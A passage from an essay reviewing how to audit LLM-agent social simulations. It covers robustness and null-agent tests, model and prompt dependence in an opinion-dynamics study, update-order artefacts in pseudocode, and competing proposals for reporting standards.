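Ye and colleagues propose an audit card for turning such results into a verdict. Researchers state their claim, list the choices they will vary, decide in advance which results would uphold the claim, report what they find and limit the claim to what the findings support. They also mark each choice as relevant or irrelevant to the social process. For example, who is connected to whom is relevant to an echo chamber, so a result that depends on it holds only for some networks. If a result depends on the layout of a persona, which has no counterpart in society, it is sensitive to the implementation.

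It was hard to set a criterion for whether a claim survives an audit. In the position paper, the echo-chamber claim held only for some networks, because the share of interactions within the same side was 46% in the most mixed network and about 54% in the other two. This implies a cutoff of 50%, which isn't the share chance would produce with three groups (for, against and neutral). Even the most mixed network had an assortativity of 0.142, so its agents favoured their own side. In the follow-up, the verdict on the same claim was "inconclusive" because nobody had specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber.

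Passing a robustness audit isn't enough either. Okun's law would appear in EconAgent however the personas were worded, because it appears even when households make their decisions by coin toss. The null-agent test and the robustness audit therefore detect different faults, and a result needs to pass both.

### When the model decides whether opinions move

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* gives an extreme example of how results can depend on the model. Its 100 agents debated in pairs for 100 rounds about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner replaces every plank. Each agent started at one end or the other of a scale from 0 to 6. The study used two small models, with ten runs per setting.

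With Gemma, a 50–50 split barely changed on any network. With Llama, opinions moved towards agreement wherever the two sides mixed. When the network maximised contact between the sides, this happened even if only 10% had started in agreement. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have found either no network effect or a large one, depending on the model.

Gemma's result changed with one addition to the prompt. When agents were also told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, Gemma populations with plenty of contact between the sides moved towards agreement, even when they started with a 30% minority. The earlier stability therefore depended on both the model and the prompt.

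The scale may have hidden some of Gemma's behaviour. An agent that rejects an argument moves one step away from the other agent's opinion, but an agent already at the end of the scale can't move any further. Agents that rejected every argument would therefore look the same as agents that ignored every argument. Starting the agents at 2 and 4 would distinguish the two, because agents that rejected arguments would move towards the extremes.

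The published pseudocode may also contain an artefact of update order. All debates in a round use the opinions agents held when the round began, and the program then records the results one after another. An agent takes part in about two debates per round, so the second result can overwrite the first. If the second debate is between two agents who already agreed, it writes back their old opinions and can erase a change from the first. Such debates are more common on segregated networks, so the overwriting itself would make opinions more stable there.

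The pseudocode also doesn't quite fit the results. On the most segregated network, agents supposedly met only like-minded agents, and under the pseudocode agents who agree never change their opinions, so no opinion should have moved. Yet some Llama agents drifted towards the middle. Either the network linked some agents who disagreed, or the program differs from the pseudocode. Anyone who rebuilt the simulation would soon find out which.

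### Proposals for a standard

Researchers disagree about what to do with such results. Wu and colleagues argue that if LLM agents vary less than people but match them on average, researchers should report only qualitative patterns of the whole population, such as whether groups segregate, and not exact shares or individual histories. If the average is wrong too, they think the simulation may be unusable. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 already made only qualitative claims about the population.

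This rule is easy to follow, but a qualitative pattern isn't always safer than a number. In Granovetter's crowd, slightly too little variety changes the outcome from a riot to no riot. Wu and colleagues recognise this and ask researchers to check variety whenever a study concerns tipping points or other outcomes that depend on differences between people. Their review included nine such studies, and only four had checked both the average and the variety.

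Ye and colleagues propose matching the thoroughness of the audit to the claim. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs a light audit, one that explains a mechanism needs a more thorough one, and one that informs policy needs the most thorough. They respond to the objection that audits cost too much by saying that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. The cost is often moderate. Testing two persona formats in four models with 30 runs each takes 240 runs, or about $1,200 at $5 per run. Testing every combination of ten two-way choices would take 1,024 settings before any repetition, so most audits will vary one choice at a time and miss effects that appear only when choices are combined.

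Wu and colleagues also suggest comparing simulations with large collections of human experiments, such as Many Labs, in which many laboratories repeated the same studies. Ye and colleagues want a common library of prompt variations. Shared tests like these would make studies comparable and stop researchers from choosing only the checks they expect to pass. But public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, so some of the human data would have to stay private until after the test.

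Li and Tao doubt that better checks on the agents are enough. They argue that LLM agents alone are not yet sufficient for social simulation, because the schedule, the rules of interaction and what agents can see may dominate the result. They want researchers to specify these formally as part of the model. The update-order problem in Nowak and May's grid supports their argument, because it arose even though the agents' rule was fully known.

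These proposals are mostly compatible. A researcher can specify the environment as Li and Tao ask, audit it, and still report only a qualitative pattern. The main disagreement is over how much weight a successful audit deserves. Ye and colleagues think a result that holds across several leading models should count for more, though less than evidence from people. I think that is right only if the models don't share the relevant bias, and even models from different companies often share errors.

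### When the real system is fragile too

Fragility alone doesn't prove that a simulation's result is an artefact. A real crowd near the tipping point in Granovetter's model might riot or stay calm because of one person, and an accurate simulation of that crowd should be just as sensitive. A standard that rejected every fragile result would favour models without tipping points.

Separating relevant from irrelevant design choices helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. When a simulation is near the boundary between two outcomes, putting a bullet list in the prompt might change each agent's behaviour by half a percentage point, and interaction between agents would amplify that change enough to alter the outcome. Although society has no equivalent of the bullet list, it might be similarly sensitive to small changes in behaviour.

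Measuring single agents in both formats can help distinguish the two cases. The population is probably near a boundary if single agents barely change while the total changes a lot. If the agents themselves change a lot, the format has in effect created different agents. GPT-5.2 seems closer to the second case, because its cooperation changed by an average of 27 points even against fixed strategies. But interaction may have enlarged the effect. The published margin of error implies that cooperation varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, mostly among pairs with the bullet list. These pairs may settle into either cooperation or defection, depending on the first few moves.

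Repeat runs with identical settings give another clue. In the majority model with no bias and β below 1, the average opinion varies between runs with a standard deviation of about

1/√(N(1 − β))

With 10,000 agents, this is 0.010 if they ignore each other, 0.014 at β = 0.5 and 0.045 at β = 0.95. Variation far above the level for independent agents suggests that a boundary may be close, even if no run has crossed it.

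Shared random influences, such as a news item that every agent sees, can also make runs vary. Running the simulation at several population sizes distinguishes the two causes. Below the boundary, the variation between runs halves whenever the population quadruples, unless there is a shared influence, in which case it levels off. Above the boundary, runs can form two groups, one for each stable outcome, and the groups stay apart as the population grows.

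The most informative test is to find the threshold at which the outcome changes under each version of the prompt. Suppose a simulated town splits into hostile camps when fewer than 20% of friendships cross party lines, and rewording the personas moves this threshold to 22%. The split is then a robust result, and only the exact threshold is uncertain. If surveys show that 60% of friendships in the real town cross party lines, both versions predict no split. If the figure is 21%, the two versions give different predictions, so the simulation can't show whether the town will split, but it supports a warning that losing a few cross-party friendships could matter. If the town splits with one wording and never with the other, the simulation provides no good evidence that such a threshold exists.
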